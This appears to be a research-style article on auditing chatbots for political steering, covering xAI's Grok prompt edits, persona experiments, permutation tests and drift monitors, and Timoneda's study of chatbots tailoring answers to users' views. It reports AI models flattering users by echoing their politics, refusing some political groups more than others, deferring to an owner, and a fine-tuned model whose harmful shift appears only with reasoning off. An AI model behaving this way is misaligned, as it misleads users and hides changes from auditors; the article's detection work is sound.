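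Other studies get different percentages because they vary different things, so none of these figures is a general estimate of how much of a chatbot's politics comes from its prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and attributed about 90% of the variation to the model. *Clash of Languages* (2026) varied the prompt's language across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, and found that language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the models for 12%.

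The distances the models moved are more useful. Averaged over the 12 personas, Grok 4.3 moved 29 points, within a range from 24 for DeepSeek's model to 33 for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A neutral persona as long as the longest ones moved DeepSeek's model only 4 points, while the most extreme political personas moved it 38, so the extra text alone did not cause the shift.

The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. Most of the models started on the left, so an owner has more room to move a typical chatbot rightward than leftward. The larger rightward shift therefore doesn't show that models obey right-wing instructions more readily. The models ended up slightly closer to the left-wing extreme under the left-wing persona than to the right-wing extreme under the right-wing one.

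More forceful instructions didn't always have more effect. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini moved less with the most radical left-wing persona than with the one a step below it. Personas could also change answers on subjects they never mentioned. In a follow-up test, a persona that combined free markets with strong authority made every model's answers to social questions more traditional, though it gave no instruction about them. With a persona that combined free markets with personal liberty, all the models stayed on the progressive side. The Times had found a somewhat similar pattern in Grok, which moved right on the economy and left on social issues after xAI told it to be more independent and distrust the media. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the models and questions were different, but it shows how an owner could shift a chatbot's answers on social issues without telling it to.

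These personas are much more forceful than real system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked prompts from 62 companies and found that most of the text concerned operations, such as tool use and answer formatting, rather than values. Bućan and colleagues also replaced the default prompt with their persona, while an owner is more likely to add a line or two to a long document. Kröger and Barkett tested something closer to this by writing a conservative Christian viewpoint into xAI's published Grok 4 prompt. Their test, which checks whether answers differ, detected the change every time, but it doesn't measure how far the answers moved politically.

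The fixed answer options may also exaggerate the effect of a persona, because they don't let a model express a mild or mixed opinion. Each persona had only one wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that rewording a persona shifted the scores of all seven models with more than a billion parameters, so a different wording of the radical leftist persona might have produced somewhat different distances.

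### Separating the prompt from training

According to Bućan and colleagues, whoever writes the prompt can move a model's usual position, but only a change to the model itself can get it to a position that no prompt can reach. Grok's leftward shift on social issues may be a sign of such a limit. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it criticizes Musk every day.

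Musk was already considering changes to Grok beyond its system prompt. In June 2025 he threatened to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" for Grok's next version, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'Far Too Much Garbage'* (2025). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that he also asked X users for "divisive facts" as training material. An ordinary replay uses the same weights throughout, so it can't detect the effect of new training material.

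An auditor can test whether a change of model moved the answers by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model. The fullest version of this test runs the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. Suppose a chatbot scores 30 points left of center with the old model and the old prompt. The new prompt alone brings it to 25, the new model alone to 15, and both together to 10. The prompt then accounts for 5 of the 20 points and the model for 15. In real results, the two effects may not add up to the total, because a new model can respond differently to the same instruction. The auditor also has to run the test before the company withdraws the old model from its API.

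Even a clean result would not show whether xAI had trained the new model on Musk's "divisive facts" or shifted its politics by accident.

### From a moved answer to the owner's intention

An auditor can check whether Grok's answers moved by asking the same questions before and after the prompt change, often enough to rule out ordinary variation. A few screenshots can't rule that out, but the Times's repeated runs are the right kind of evidence. Showing that the prompt caused the change requires rerunning the questions with only the prompt changed. The Times did this too, and included Unprompted Grok as a further comparison.

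However, the Times compared whole versions of the prompt, which could differ in several lines. To find out which line mattered, a tester has to remove one line at a time and ask the same questions again. xAI tested the retired instructions behind the antisemitic posts this way, according to the account Willison reproduced. Outsiders could do the same with the published lines, for instance by running the July 6 prompt with and without the sentence on media bias. If Grok still blamed the left for more violence without that sentence, the permission for politically incorrect claims would be the likelier cause.

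The Decoder concludes from the Unprompted Grok comparison that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the prompt caused it, but can't show that anyone intended the slant. Someone writing a prompt may not foresee its effects, and it is hard to explain the third of the answers that moved left as something Musk ordered.

Grok may also favor Musk without his having ordered it. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee for the February instruction that protected Musk, so it may not have come from him. In July, Grok 4 deferred to Musk although Willison found no instruction telling it to.

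eWeek reports that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. That would be close to proof of intent, but the prompt Willison obtained contains no such line, and on July 15 xAI told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The same article attributes the "MechaHitler" posts to a rogue employee, which was xAI's explanation for the May incident, not the July one.

Evidence of intention has to come from what the owner wrote, said or did. For the violence answer, that evidence is fairly good, because the July instruction on media bias addressed Musk's June complaint about legacy media. Users had also complained publicly about Grok's rightward tilt before xAI restored the permission for politically incorrect claims, so the company almost certainly knew how people thought the line affected the answers. xAI therefore probably wanted Grok to be less deferential to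 the media and more willing to offend liberals, but this doesn't show that anyone chose the particular answer about violence. Outside tests can't settle that question, though internal messages or test results from before the edit could.

An auditor can still check whether the changes fit the owner's particular interests rather than a general political direction. Posztos (2026) did this in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, which compares biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, with those in Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

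Grokipedia showed no extra bias in its treatment of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. It exaggerated the differences between politicians, moving the most liberal ones further left and the most conservative ones further right. This counts against the simple explanation that Musk's model helps the candidates he funds, but it doesn't rule out steering, since an owner might care about a party's ideas and not its candidates.

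A similar check on Grok would focus on questions where Musk disagrees with most Republicans, or where he cares about something few of them mention. If Grok's answers to those questions moved toward Musk's views after an edit, a general shift to the right couldn't explain it. This is why the switch to low fertility rates attracted so much attention, although it is a single answer and Grok may have looked up what Musk thought.

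## How can an auditor tell a real change from random variation?

A chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, even when its owner has changed nothing, so two different answers on two dates are not evidence of steering. An auditor has to measure how much the answers vary on their own, then check whether the difference between the dates is too large for that variation to explain. The usual tool is a permutation test, which requires only the answers.

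Some of the variation is deliberate. A model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. But answers vary even at temperature zero, when the model should always pick the most likely word. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to servers handling many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic and can slightly alter the calculation. A provider may also send successive requests to different hardware.

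Answers that vary for these reasons can look as if they were deliberately changed. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, the MIT team asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, at temperature zero and with no internet access, about recent stories about Joe Biden that might affect the election. One answer began with Biden's falling approval ratings and the investigation of his son, and a later one began with classified documents and Biden's age. Someone with only those two answers might have suspected that Google had changed something.

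### A test on one question

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot three times in June and three times in July whether cities should cap rents, and scores each answer from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favor). The June scores are 40, 45 and 50, and the July scores are 60, 65 and 70. The average rises 20 points, from 45 to 65.

If nothing changed between the two months, the dates are irrelevant, and the six answers could just as easily have come in any other order. The auditor therefore puts all six scores in one pile, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and works out the difference in averages each time, ignoring its sign. There are 20 ways to do this, including these four:

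| Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 50 | 60, 65, 70 | 20 |
| 40, 45, 60 | 50, 65, 70 | 13.3 |
| 45, 50, 70 | 40, 60, 65 | 0 |
| 60, 65, 70 | 40, 45, 50 | 20 |

Only the real split and its mirror image produce a difference as large as 20. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least that large, which is 2 out of 20, or 0.10. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a change real. With only three answers from each month, the p-value can't get that low, even though every July score is higher than every June score.

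Suppose the auditor asks once more in each month and gets a 45 in June and a 65 in July. Eight scores can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03, which passes. If the 60 had come in June and the 50 in July, four of the 70 splits would be at least as extreme as the real one, and the p-value would be 0.057, too high to pass.

A p-value of 0.03 means that if nothing had changed, random variation would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 3% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the owner did nothing.

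### From scores to whole answers

Scoring answers takes time and requires a decision about what counts as left or right. Kröger and Barkett avoid both with a test that compares the text directly. They took it from *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* by Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025), who designed it for companies that suspect someone has copied their system prompt. Levin and colleagues called it Prompt Detective. Kröger and Barkett realized that it could also compare one chatbot with itself at two dates:

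1. The auditor chooses some questions on a sensitive topic, asks each one several times, and saves the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
2. A separate language model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The auditor averages the earlier vectors, averages the later ones, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.
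4. For each question, a program pools the earlier and later answers, shuffles them, divides them into two new groups, and recalculates the similarity. It does this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something changed.

The program shuffles answers only within each question because answers about school prayer differ from answers about gun laws. If it shuffled answers to different questions together, one group could get more answers about prayer, and the groups would then differ for a reason unrelated to the date. That would make large differences look ordinary and hide real changes.

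Using several questions also makes up for having few answers to each. With three answers on each side, one question's answers can be split in 20 ways, but five such questions give 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 3.2 million, combinations. Programs estimate the p-value from a random selection of these instead of trying them all. Kröger and Barkett's formula can give a p-value of exactly zero, which only means that none of the selected combinations was as extreme as the real result.

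### How well it works

Kröger and Barkett tried the method on pairs of system prompts. The second prompt in each pair had an added slant, except in the control pairs, where the two prompts were identical. In one experiment they added religious identities, such as "You are a Christian who believes in the divinity of Jesus". In another they told the model to sympathize with a political controversy, usually a conspiracy theory, and to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered general subjects, such as economic inequality and what schools should teach, and never touched on the controversy itself.

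| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Published Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

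Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 changes. It gave five false alarms in 196 control pairs, fewer than the roughly ten expected by chance at a threshold of 0.05.

Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of Grok's prompt, so the perfect score of 37 successes shows that the test can detect that edit repeatedly, not that it can detect 37 different edits. Their edit was also heavier than xAI's own edit in July 2025, which added two instructions. They added one instruction and rewrote four others, including one that now told Grok to evaluate media viewpoints against "biblical values". The altered prompt also has slightly different wording in a line about subscription prices, so part of the difference in the answers may have had nothing to do with religion.

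A more serious weakness is that the control prompts were identical. The experiments therefore show that the test can detect a changed prompt, but they don't show that it can tell a political change from a harmless one. A better control for the conspiracy experiment would have told the model that it belonged to a close-knit community of gardeners.

Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that their test can flag harmless edits. Levin and colleagues had found that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. The test could therefore flag a company's instruction to give shorter answers as well as an instruction to distrust the media.

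The result also has no direction. Cosine similarity falls whether the answers move left, move right or just become more polite.

Comparing averages can miss some changes. Suppose a chatbot scores 50 on rent caps every time in June, but in July it alternates between 20 and 80. The average is still 50, although users now get a strong opinion one way or the other. Leshin and colleagues use energy distance, which would detect this change because it compares the gaps between answers from different dates with the gaps between answers from the same date. They calculate it separately for each question before adding up the results, so changes on different questions can't cancel out.

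### What happens when the test runs every week

A significance threshold of 0.05 means that, on average, one in 20 tests of an unchanged chatbot will give a false alarm. That rate is tolerable for a single test but too high for a monitoring program. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week for a year runs 1,040 tests. If the owner never changes anything, about 52 of them will be false alarms, or one a week. In any week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent.

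The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 ÷ 1,040 is about 0.000048, or one in 20,800. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5% or less. It also makes the test less sensitive, so it may miss a subtle edit that the old threshold would have caught. The program needs more than 20,000 shuffles per test just to estimate a p-value that small.

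The auditor could instead keep the 0.05 threshold but repeat every positive test with new answers. If the two tests are independent, an unchanged topic will test positive both times once in 400 tries, which would leave two or three false alarms a year. But the tests aren't independent if both use the same baseline, because an unlucky baseline will make every later sample look different even if nothing has changed. The auditor can avoid this by saving a large baseline and keeping half of it for the second test.

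Leshin and colleagues solve the problem differently in Stability Monitor, a system that tests models through their APIs every few hours. It combines the results of successive tests using e-values, which work like bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes the whole balance at each test. If nothing has changed, the odds never favor the auditor, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how many tests there are. An auditor tracking 20 topics could keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5% by setting a target of $400 for each topic.

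In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues swapped in a different model, a newer version and a compressed copy. Stability Monitor detected each swap at its next check, but it took 18 hourly checks to detect a small change in the temperature setting, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct but unrelated to anyone's opinions.

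### How much do answers move in practice?

The MIT team's record, which runs from July 23 to November 12, 2024, is still the best from an election. The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, such as with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of 12,606 prompts. The project cost the team $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

One election study divided its questions by whether the news should affect the answers. Answers about what a candidate did before 2024 shouldn't change during the campaign, but predictions of the winner might. The study also included arithmetic, medical and general-knowledge questions unrelated to the election. This helps an auditor separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the world. If answers about a candidate's past suddenly shift, the news is an unlikely cause.

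Most models' answers fluctuated a little from day to day, and some also jumped and stayed at the new level. GPT-4o's answers jumped on October 2, when OpenAI replaced the May version with the August version. The team could not explain a jump on September 24 or one on September 3, which affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The September 3 jump may have come from a change in the team's own software, since the team switched to a different Perplexity model that day. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, and the team was using a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was supposed to stay fixed. An auditor should rule out changes in its own software before accusing an owner.

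The jump also reflected a trivial change in wording. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by writing that accurate figures were "not possible". Afterward it apologized before declining in much the same words. A statistical test can easily detect such a difference across hundreds of answers, even though it would not have mattered to voters.

A smaller study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, autumn 2026), used the consumer chatbots themselves. Five versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral scored 40 actions by presidents from Obama to Trump's second term, on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Scores from the two runs on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral.

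From one day to the next, the difference grew by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the daily reordering of the list of actions. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 more, except for Mistral. Reordering a questionnaire can therefore affect the answers as much as several weeks of updates and news, so auditors have good reason to keep the questionnaire identical.

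Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On the same days it wrote longer comments and gave lower scores to a separate list of proposed reforms, but its scores for the presidents' actions hardly moved.
- On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The scores became milder and the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about a point out of five. At first, the only visible sign was a renamed menu option.
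- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 judged all four administrations more neutrally than usual. It returned to normal on the day of the release. Anthropic's archive shows no edit to the system prompt in that period, and nobody outside the company knows the cause.

To test the Sonnet result, Vasilyev shuffled whole days instead of single answers. Days are the right unit because answers from the same day probably come from the same version of the service and so aren't independent evidence. There are 475,020 ways to choose six days from the 29 compared, and fewer than one in 10,000 gave a difference in comment length as large as the real one. By the same arithmetic as in the rent example, an auditor with only three days before a change and three after can't get a p-value below 0.10, no matter how many questions the chatbot answers each day.

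Vasilyev had picked out the five unusual days in the Opus results after seeing the data, and anyone can find five odd days in a month of results. Vasilyev therefore also compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, because Anthropic had set that date. Although the first group included four ordinary days, 11 of 12 measures differed between the groups at the 0.05 level.

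Slow drift can also have a political direction. Vasilyev cites Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right, often when a new version came out.

### Cheaper alarms

Asking hundreds of political questions every day is expensive, so some researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" every hour. They ignore the reply and record the probabilities the model assigned to its possible first words, which some APIs, including xAI's, provide. They then use a permutation test to compare the average probabilities over time.

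Checking a model every hour for a year costs 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers. In laboratory tests, the cheaper method could detect a single step of further training. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 versions of models from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, including one in Grok 4 in the second half of 2025. In June and July 2025, the team had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI didn't reply, and two other companies declined to give details.

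*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for APIs that hide the probabilities. The researchers search for prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two first words. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model is enough to change which word it outputs. They found such prompts for most of the 131 live services they tested.

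An answer to the prompt "x" has no political content, and these methods can't distinguish a new political instruction from a new graphics card. Like other API tests, they can also miss an edit made only in the consumer app. An auditor can use them to decide when to run more expensive tests.

### First the change, then its direction

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using cheap checks to trigger more thorough investigations. An auditor studying a chatbot's politics can do the same, first testing whether the answers changed and then testing which way they moved.

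The first stage needs a baseline saved in advance, because old models become unavailable. Timoneda notes that Grok 3 is no longer available. For the 2026 midterms, the LLM Election Observatory has been collecting models' answers to questions about election fraud, individual candidates and control of the Senate, according to *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026). Chara Podimata, one of the MIT researchers, told Fortune that long-running studies like theirs should cover every future election.

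After establishing a baseline, the auditor tests on a fixed schedule, checks every apparent change by collecting new answers, and includes some questions unrelated to politics. If the answers to those questions have also changed, the most likely cause is a general update. If only the political answers have changed, an edit to the political instructions becomes more plausible, although the news could have the same effect on a chatbot with web search.

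In the second stage, blind graders score the old and new answers for political leaning. The auditor then runs the permutation test on the scores, as in the rent example, and reports how far and in which direction they moved. With Vasilyev's data, this would distinguish the Sonnet episode, which barely affected the judgments of presidents, from the Opus episode, which moved them toward zero.

The second stage needs more answers than the first, because it has to measure the size of a change and not just detect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to calculate the smallest change a test can detect. The paper measures traits such as self-interest in two small models, but the method also applies to politics. For a test to detect a change four times out of five, the change must be at least 2.8 standard errors, where the standard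 error is the typical size of the random difference between two samples.

Suppose a chatbot takes the left-wing side of a question half the time, and the auditor has 100 answers from before an edit and 100 from after. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the test will reliably detect only a shift of 20 points or more. Detecting a shift of 10 points takes 400 answers from each period. For surveys with many questions, Kaplan found that most of the random variation came from the models being tested, and only 2 to 16% from the model that graded the answers. Extra money is therefore better spent on more questions than on a better grader. Six rewordings of one question give less information than six separate questions, because their answers tend to move together.

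Kaplan also found that a change can be invisible in one mode and large in another. One model trained on mostly harmful medical advice behaved normally when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often than a version trained on correct advice. An auditor who tests a chatbot only in its reasoning mode could miss a shift that affects everyone who uses the faster mode.

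When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. If the share of left-wing answers in the example went from 50% to 52%, with 100 answers in each group, the auditor could not conclude that the chatbot was unchanged, because the data would still be consistent with a real shift of up to about 14 points.

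## What do repeated surveys miss about the chatbot people use?

A survey that asks a chatbot the same political questions every week can miss a change in whom the chatbot answers. The average answer may stay the same even if the chatbot starts giving opinions to conservatives and stops giving them to liberals, or the reverse. Many surveys also query the model through the API, and the app may respond differently. An owner could exploit either gap, and nobody can collect the missing data later because companies withdraw old versions.

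### Who gets an answer

Most survey questions give a chatbot no information about the person asking. Real users give it plenty, and may have mentioned their church, their union or a politician they can't stand before they ask what the chatbot thinks.

Timoneda tested how much this matters with 7,500 scripted conversations. The design resembles experiments in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and count the replies. Here, the scripted users differed only in the political views they revealed, which Timoneda assigned at random. The experiment covered six models and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a trivial control, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda registered the questions, scoring rules and main analyses before collecting any data, so they could not have been chosen to fit the results.

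In the abortion script, the user says hello, mentions an upcoming vote and describes their view over several messages. The strongly conservative user calls abortion "murder, plain and simple", and the strongly liberal one wants it "legal, full stop". Three milder versions fall in between, and in another the user reveals nothing. Every user then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a straight answer. Each model went through each version 50 times.

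Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. They first decided whether the chatbot had taken a position. An answer that only listed both sides counted as a refusal, but "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position because the chatbot presented it as its own view. The graders then scored each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They classified 94% of the answers the same way. Both were among the six models tested, but the main results hold with either grader alone.

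| Model | Refused | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Average positions across user groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 90% | 76% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 5% | 35% | Moderate |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 24% | 14% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 26% | 16% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 31% | 9% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
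| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and adjusted its answer to the user, which is called accommodation. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and gave strong conservatives answers that averaged near the middle. Claude was seven times as likely to give an opinion to a strong conservative as to a strong liberal, but some of those conservatives got a liberal answer. Grok rarely took a position, but when it did, it gave even strong liberals an answer slightly on the restrictive side.

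An ordinary survey would have found almost none of this. When the user revealed nothing and asked the question once, GPT almost always answered and the other five models refused at least 98% of the time, so the five would have looked equally unwilling to answer.

Results on one contested topic don't carry over to another. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the time on abortion but only about a third of the time on Catalan independence. On a scale where 10 means full support for independence, its positions ranged from 1.74 with strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 with strong supporters of independence. Grok took a position on independence in 56% of its answers to the strong supporters of unity but only 5% to the strong supporters of independence. Claude had treated conservatives differently on abortion, but it refused nearly everyone on independence.

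On pizza, every model moved toward the user's taste. Grok, DeepSeek and Gemma largely agreed with users who hated pineapple, with average scores between 0.9 and 3.2 out of 10. Gemma could therefore accommodate users, although it had refused all 900 times on abortion. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing ability. The pizza results rule out a missing ability, but "policy" suggests a decision, and the pattern could be an accident of training. Raters might have marked down opinions on abortion without anyone deciding that Claude should answer conservatives more often.

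The models were much firmer on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, four of them gave skeptics and believers almost the same answer. Grok scored 9.64 with no information about the user, where 10 means that warming is mainly human-caused and a serious threat. But it averaged 6.78 with strong skeptics, and about a quarter of its answers to skeptics took their side outright. A survey with anonymous questions would have recorded only the 9.64 and missed this shift.

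A survey that adds user identities could get the direction of the bias wrong if it reveals them in only one way. For some of its 2024 questions, the MIT team put a label such as "I am a Democrat" in front, whereas the users in Timoneda's experiment only voice opinions. Timoneda cites research by Fu and colleagues showing that labels and opinions affect answers separately. Timoneda also cites a study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models accommodated conservatives more than liberals when the prompt stated the user's identity outright. In Timoneda's own abortion conversations, most models accommodated liberals more readily as the users described their views, though Claude and Grok did not.

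#### Opinions outside the direct question

A chatbot can also start agreeing with users before they ask for its position. Timoneda had the graders score the replies that each model gave while the user was still describing a view on abortion. DeepSeek's average score with strong conservatives fell from a neutral 5.07 on the first reply to 2.92 on the fourth. With strong liberals, it rose from 6.57 to 6.91. DeepSeek usually declined to answer the direct question that followed, but by then it had already expressed some agreement with each user. This part of the analysis was exploratory and not in the registered plan.

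At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should "just have free access to guns". When the user strongly opposed abortion, Grok took a position on guns in 46 answers, and 16 of those were a bare "Yes". It never gave that answer to supporters of abortion rights. No other model's answers about guns clearly followed the user's politics.

The finding about Grok is fragile. One of the two graders scored "Yes" and "No" the same on this question, and with that grader alone the effect was no longer statistically significant. But the count of bare "Yes" answers, which doesn't depend on either grader's scores, shows an effect in the same direction. The script also makes the effect more likely, because the user has just asked the chatbot to guess their politics.

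### Why refusals shouldn't count as middle answers

Many graders give a refusal a 5, the middle of the scale, so a chatbot that treats people very differently can look moderate. One argument for this score is that a reader who sees both sides may well not be pushed either way.

If a chatbot told 10% of conservative users that abortion should always be illegal (scored 0) and refused to answer the other 90% (scored 5), its average would be 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Timoneda set the neutral range at 4 to 6 before the experiment, so this chatbot would count as neutral even though every opinion it gave was as extreme as the scale allows.

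DeepSeek came close to this in practice. It took a position in only 16% of its answers to strong conservatives, and those answers averaged 0.09. If refusals are scored as 5, the overall average rises to about 4.2, which is inside the neutral range.

The same thing happens to the measure of accommodation, which is the number of points a model's answer moves for each step from conservative to liberal:

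| Model | Positions only | Refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Scoring refusals as 5 can also have the opposite effect. On climate change, Gemma refused about half the time with skeptics and almost never with anyone else. Its usual answer was 10, so scoring those refusals as 5 raised its measured accommodation from 0.20 to 0.69. Each refusal then looks like a claim that the evidence is evenly balanced, although the positions Gemma did take with strong skeptics averaged 9.47.

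Leaving refusals out can also skew the results, because the few positions a model does state may come from unusual conversations. The gap between liberals and conservatives might then partly reflect which conversations produced an answer. If every refusal were counted as the position that would shrink the gap most, the gap would disappear for every model except GPT.

Timoneda also ran a less extreme check, using a method by the economist David Lee. DeepSeek took positions more often with strong liberals than with strong conservatives, so the check discards the surplus, about 40% of the answers to liberals. It does this twice, discarding the most permissive answers the first time and the least permissive the second. The gap between the two groups is at least 7.8 points both times. The check assumes that making a user more liberal can only add answers, never remove any. For Claude, the same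 check gives a range from a small gap in the opposite direction to a gap of 4.6 points. The study therefore has a solid finding about whom Claude answered, but not about what it told them.

For each group of users, an auditor should report the share who got a position from the chatbot, the average position, and the number of answers in that average. The share matters as much as the average for steering, because an owner who wanted to influence conservatives could have the chatbot give them opinions and refuse everyone else. No single user would notice, since a liberal who was refused would not know that a conservative got an opinion.

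### Two releases of Grok

Grok's behavior changed in this way between two versions. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, saved the conversations, and ran the script again on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average went from 5.10 to 4.72. Someone running a regular survey could easily dismiss that change, but the results by group are far more striking.

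| User | Grok 3 took a position | Grok 3 average | Grok 4.3 took a position | Grok 4.3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3's answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases. Grok 4.3's answers to them scored 4.7 on the first question and 3.9 by the last, which leans toward restriction. Grok 4.3 also took positions in conversations with conservatives far more often than Grok 3 did.

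The overall average hid this for two reasons. Refusals made up 87% of Grok 3's answers and 80% of Grok 4.3's, so most of the scores in each average were fives. Also, of the 100 positions Grok 3 took, 44 were with moderate liberals and averaged about 5, while the rest lay toward the two ends of the scale and partly canceled each other out.

Excluding refusals, the average falls from 5.7 to 3.6. The table implies that Grok 4.3 would have averaged about 4.5 if it had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3. Changes in what it told each group therefore account for 1.3 points of the drop, and the larger share of conservatives among those it answered accounts for the other 0.9.

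Timoneda describes the newer version of Grok as significantly more conservative. That is right overall, but moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers than before (3.58, up from 1.90). The change looks more like Grok no longer agreeing with liberals and answering conservatives more readily than like a uniform move to the right.

A survey that asked only once would have found very few positions to compare. Grok 3 took a position in response to the first question in three of 250 conversations, and it gave 84 of its 100 positions only after the user had pressed twice. Grok 4.3 took a position in response to the first question 33 times.

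The evidence has weaknesses. The February conversations were not part of the registered study, and a single model, GPT-5.5, graded both sets. The averages for strong liberals come from 34 answers by Grok 3 and 44 by Grok 4.3, some of them from the same conversation. A drop of almost five points is too large for this to explain, but the strong conservatives' figure for Grok 3 comes from only two answers, so it means little.

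The comparison also can't show why Grok changed. Timoneda notes that the direction of the change fits Musk's public statements, but that it could equally be a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 has been withdrawn, so nobody can look for the cause by running the same system prompt on both versions.

### The API and the app

Timoneda describes the six systems as deployed, but tested three through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and ran the other three on local machines. The tests did not include the system prompts used in consumer apps. The results are good evidence of how these models respond to different users, but the apps might respond differently.

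The gap between the model tested and the chatbot people use is widest for Google. Its chatbot is Gemini, but the model tested was Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Gemma's refusals on abortion resemble Gemini's tendency to list both sides in the Washington Post's test, but Gemini users can't assume the app would treat everyone alike. Urman and Makhortykh, whom Timoneda cites, found in one test that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

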